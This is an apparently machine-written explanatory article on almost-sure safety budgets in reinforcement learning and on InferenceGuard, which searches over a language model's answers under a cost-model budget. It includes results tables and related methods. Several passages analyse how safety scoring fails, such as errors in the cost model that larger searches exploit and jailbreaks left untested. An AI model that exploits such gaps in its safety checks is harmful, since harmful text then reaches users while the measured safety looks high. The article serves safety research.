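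The usual way to enforce an expected limit is the *Lagrangian* method, which adds λ times the safety cost to the task cost and increases λ for as long as the strategy exceeds the limit on average. Both strategies from the opening example have the same average penalty for any λ, so the method cannot distinguish them. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports a related effect in agents that learned to balance a double pendulum. The agents prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and met the limit only on average.

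In a finite model with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best strategy under an expected limit in polynomial time. Under the stronger, almost-sure limit, the problem includes the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. At each step the controller takes or leaves an item with a weight and a value, and the total weight of the items it takes must fit the budget on every run. Under an expected limit, it could decide at random whether to take the last item. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) credits McMahan and Zhu (2024) with hardness and approximation results for limits that must hold at every step almost surely.

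### Making the remaining budget part of the state

Sootla and colleagues turn the almost-sure limit into an ordinary learning problem. As with the charge of the delivery vehicle, they add the remaining budget to the state. They call it *z*, and update it by

*z*₀ = *d*, *z*ₜ₊₁ = (*z*ₜ − *l*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)) / γ.

Dividing by γ puts the remaining budget on the same scale as the next step's cost. With *d* = 10 and γ = 1/2, costs of 4 and then 5 use up 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 of the budget. The remaining 3.5 allows a cost of up to 14 at the next step, and the formula gives *z*₂ = 14. Costs are never negative, so once *z* falls below zero, it stays negative. A run therefore stays within the budget if and only if *z* never becomes negative.

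The second change makes the task cost infinite whenever *z* is negative. If an optimal strategy for this new problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget almost surely, and no other strategy that does so has a lower task cost. This is because a strategy that overspends with positive probability has an infinite expected cost, and the new and old task costs are the same for strategies that never overspend.

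The finite-cost assumption fails if every strategy risks overspending, because every strategy then has infinite cost. In that case, the theorem guarantees nothing. The other assumptions are technical: the task costs with a finite penalty are bounded, nonnegative and lower semicontinuous, the set of actions is compact, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action. They ensure that an optimal strategy for a finite penalty needs to depend only on the state and the remaining budget.

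A learning algorithm cannot work with infinite costs, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite penalty *n* instead. As *n* grows, the optimal values converge to those of the infinite penalty, but for any finite *n* the agent may still accept a risk. If a shortcut saves 5 units of task cost and overspends with probability *p*, a single penalty of 200 deters the agent only if *p* is above 2.5 per cent. In the experiments, values of *n* up to 100 reduced the number of runs with extreme safety costs, but 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

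With a moderate *n*, the method kept every test run of a pendulum task within budget, while the Lagrangian methods did not. In a harder navigation task, a few runs overspent. Each test had 100 runs, and a strategy that overspends in 1% of runs on average would still keep all 100 within budget more than a third of the time. With *z* removed from the state, the agent on the double pendulum left much of its budget unused and did its task worse.

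Unlike a shield, the method does not protect the agent during training, because the agent learns about the penalty by exceeding its budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) combines the budget with a form of pruning for agents that learn from recorded data. If the current budget allows at least one action in the current state, the agent may choose only from the allowed actions.

### Text generation as a decision process

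*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models. A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and the answer so far, an action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the answer. A second model, the *cost model*, scores how harmful the partial answer is, and these scores use up a budget of 10. A third, the *reward model*, scores how helpful the complete answer is.

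The only randomness in this process is the language model's choice of tokens. Any overspending happens within finitely many tokens, so if a strategy can overspend, it does so with positive probability. A strategy that keeps within the budget almost surely therefore does so surely. Such a strategy exists for a prompt whenever at least one answer fits the budget, because the model can always give that answer. Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one". That phrase would normally describe limit-sure success, but almost-sure and limit-sure success coincide here for the same reason.

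The theorem by Ji and colleagues has the same form as the one by Sootla and colleagues. If an optimal strategy for the problem with infinite penalties exists and has a finite cost, it stays within the budget almost surely. The proof also assumes nonnegative safety costs and the technical conditions on task costs and transitions. Ji and colleagues want to choose tokens based on the language model's internal state instead of the text, so they add the assumption that this state, together with the remaining budget, determines the costs and transitions exactly as the text does.

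### Searching for an answer within the budget

Their program, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and searches among its possible answers. In the experiments it worked as follows.

1. Sample 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. Give every continuation that is over budget a large penalty, and score the others by how helpful they are.
3. If none is acceptable, sample once more, avoiding the tokens that the failed continuations had at the same positions.
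4. Keep the best quarter and continue from there, up to a maximum length of 128 tokens.

A continuation can be within budget and still lead to an answer that exceeds it. Ji and colleagues therefore train a *critic*, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters, to predict whether any budget will be left at the end and how good the complete answer will be. Its inputs are the language model's internal state and the remaining budget. The search penalises a continuation unless the critic's estimate that it will stay within budget is above 0.5.

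The critic learns from five sampled answers to each training prompt, so it predicts how the unguided model would finish, not whether a safe ending exists. It may reject a beginning that has a safe but unusual ending, and it may accept one that it gives only a 51 per cent chance of ending safely.

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 37,400 training and 3,400 test samples, using two models with seven billion parameters. Alpaca-7B has no safety training, while Beaver-7B-v3 does. The comparison methods either penalized the safety cost or used the remaining safety budget. Best-of-N samples *N* complete answers and picks the best. Beam search builds answers in blocks, as InferenceGuard does, but does not learn from failed attempts. ARGS picks one token at a time.

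| Method | Alpaca within budget | Alpaca reward | Alpaca seconds per answer | Beaver within budget | Beaver reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Best-of-200, price | 54.2% | 5.25 | 58 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Best-of-200, budget | 60.1% | 7.51 | 58 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| beam search, price | 50.2% | 6.58 | 32 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| beam search, budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
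| ARGS, cost model only | 81.6% | 0.19 | 78 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 |

The penalty and the budget differ in these results much as they do in theory. With 200 samples from Alpaca, the penalty produced a lower average cost than the budget (−0.72 against 0.67), but fewer answers within budget. A penalty keeps rewarding lower cost even after an answer is safe, which can make answers less helpful.

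### Where the missing nine per cent comes from

The theorem guarantees that 100 per cent of answers stay within the safety budget, but InferenceGuard reached 91 per cent with Alpaca. Errors in the cost model cannot explain this gap, because Ji and colleagues used it both to guide the search and to score the answers.

Most of the gap comes from the finite search. Without the critic, InferenceGuard checks the actual costs after each block, and it still failed on 12 per cent of prompts. If every sample from Alpaca had the average 29.5 per cent chance of fitting the budget, twenty samples would all fail on only one prompt in a thousand. Yet when best-of-N drew 500 samples, a third of its chosen answers were over budget, so for many prompts the model hardly ever writes a safe answer on its own. A second attempt that avoids the tokens of failed attempts helps with such prompts, and it is the main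 difference between InferenceGuard without the critic and beam search with a budget.

Adding the critic raised the rate by another three points, so looking ahead helped even though the predictions are imperfect. The published rates do not separate remaining failures caused by the critic's mistakes from those where the search found nothing.

If the second round also fails, the algorithm continues with the samples it has. It could instead keep sampling, like the sender on the lossy channel, and would then almost surely find an acceptable answer whenever the language model can write one. Or it could stop and give a fixed refusal, which would guarantee that every run stays within the budget, as long as the cost model accepts the refusal.

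Beaver's 100 per cent is consistent with the theorem but does not confirm it. After 3,400 successes, the failure rate on similar prompts could still be about one in 1,100. The test also did not cover *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Ji and colleagues leave those to future work.

The assumption of nonnegative costs also fails. With Beaver, the average cost was negative for every method. A negative cost restores some of the budget, so an answer can exceed the budget partway through and still end within it. For example, with a budget of 10, an answer whose costs are 12 and then −5 exceeds the budget at first but ends at 7. A search that requires a positive balance throughout still ends within budget, but it may discard answers that would have returned to within budget. Checking only the final total allows harmless sentences to cancel out a harmful one.

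### When the cost model is wrong

Even a perfect search would guarantee only that the cost model's scores stay within the budget. Whether the text is harmless depends on the cost model's accuracy, and a larger search can make its errors more likely to affect the output. Suppose the cost model wrongly accepts one harmful answer in a thousand, and that for some prompt the language model writes only harmful answers. A single sample is accepted with probability 0.1 per cent. With 500 independent samples, the probability that at least one is accepted is 39 per cent, and the search then returns a harmful answer. With 5,000 samples the probability is 99 per cent, so the larger search raises the safety rate measured by the cost model but lowers the actual rate.

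Huang, Block and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the corresponding problem for helpfulness, where more sampling can make answers worse because it favours those the reward model overrates. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes the same point about searches with a safety cost. More samples lead to the best answer if the reward and cost models are accurate and the language model covers the best answers, but they may not if either the reward or the cost model has errors. The paper's method trains the language model for safety first, so that a short search is enough. With ten samples, over 90 per cent of the trained model's answers were safe, compared with 60 per cent for an earlier method, Safe RLHF.

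### What has changed since

Ji and colleagues' paper, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) proves a similar almost-sure theorem for training a small language model to imitate a larger one. It also shows that the extra state is unnecessary there, because the text so far determines all past costs and hence the remaining budget. A pendulum's position, by contrast, does not show how much of the budget the agent has used.

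*Safety Game* (2025) adds the fallback that InferenceGuard lacks. For each prompt, it compares a finite set of candidate answers, including a safe default, and solves a linear program that caps the risk relative to the default. The default always meets this cap, so the program has a solution, but the cap relies on estimates of risk.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), which comes from research on copyright, offers a guarantee that needs no cost model. It starts from a reference model assumed to be safe and limits how far another model may depart from it. At each step, the method computes the largest factor by which any possible next token is more likely than under the reference model, and subtracts the logarithm of this factor from a budget *K*. Unspent budget carries over to later tokens. Because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, no text can be more than *e*ᴷ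 times as likely as under the reference model. If the reference model reproduces a protected passage with probability 10⁻⁹ and *e*ᴷ is 1,000, the guided model does so with probability at most 10⁻⁶. The program can compute these factors exactly, so the bound holds in practice as well as in theory. However, the guarantee is only as good as the reference model, and it is almost-sure only if the reference model gives the unwanted text probability zero.

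Two papers from the second half of 2026 use weaker limits. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) goes back to limiting the expected cost and estimates the Lagrange multiplier λ from a small set of examples. For methods that sample whole answers, λ corresponds to the solution of the constrained problem, but for methods that choose token by token, it is only a heuristic.

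*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes the budget in the state of a multi-turn agent and requires the probability of overspending to be at most δ for every starting budget. This probability is an average over tasks. With δ = 5 per cent, an agent could therefore overspend every time on one kind of task, if that kind made up at most 5 per cent of its tasks and it stayed within budget on the rest.
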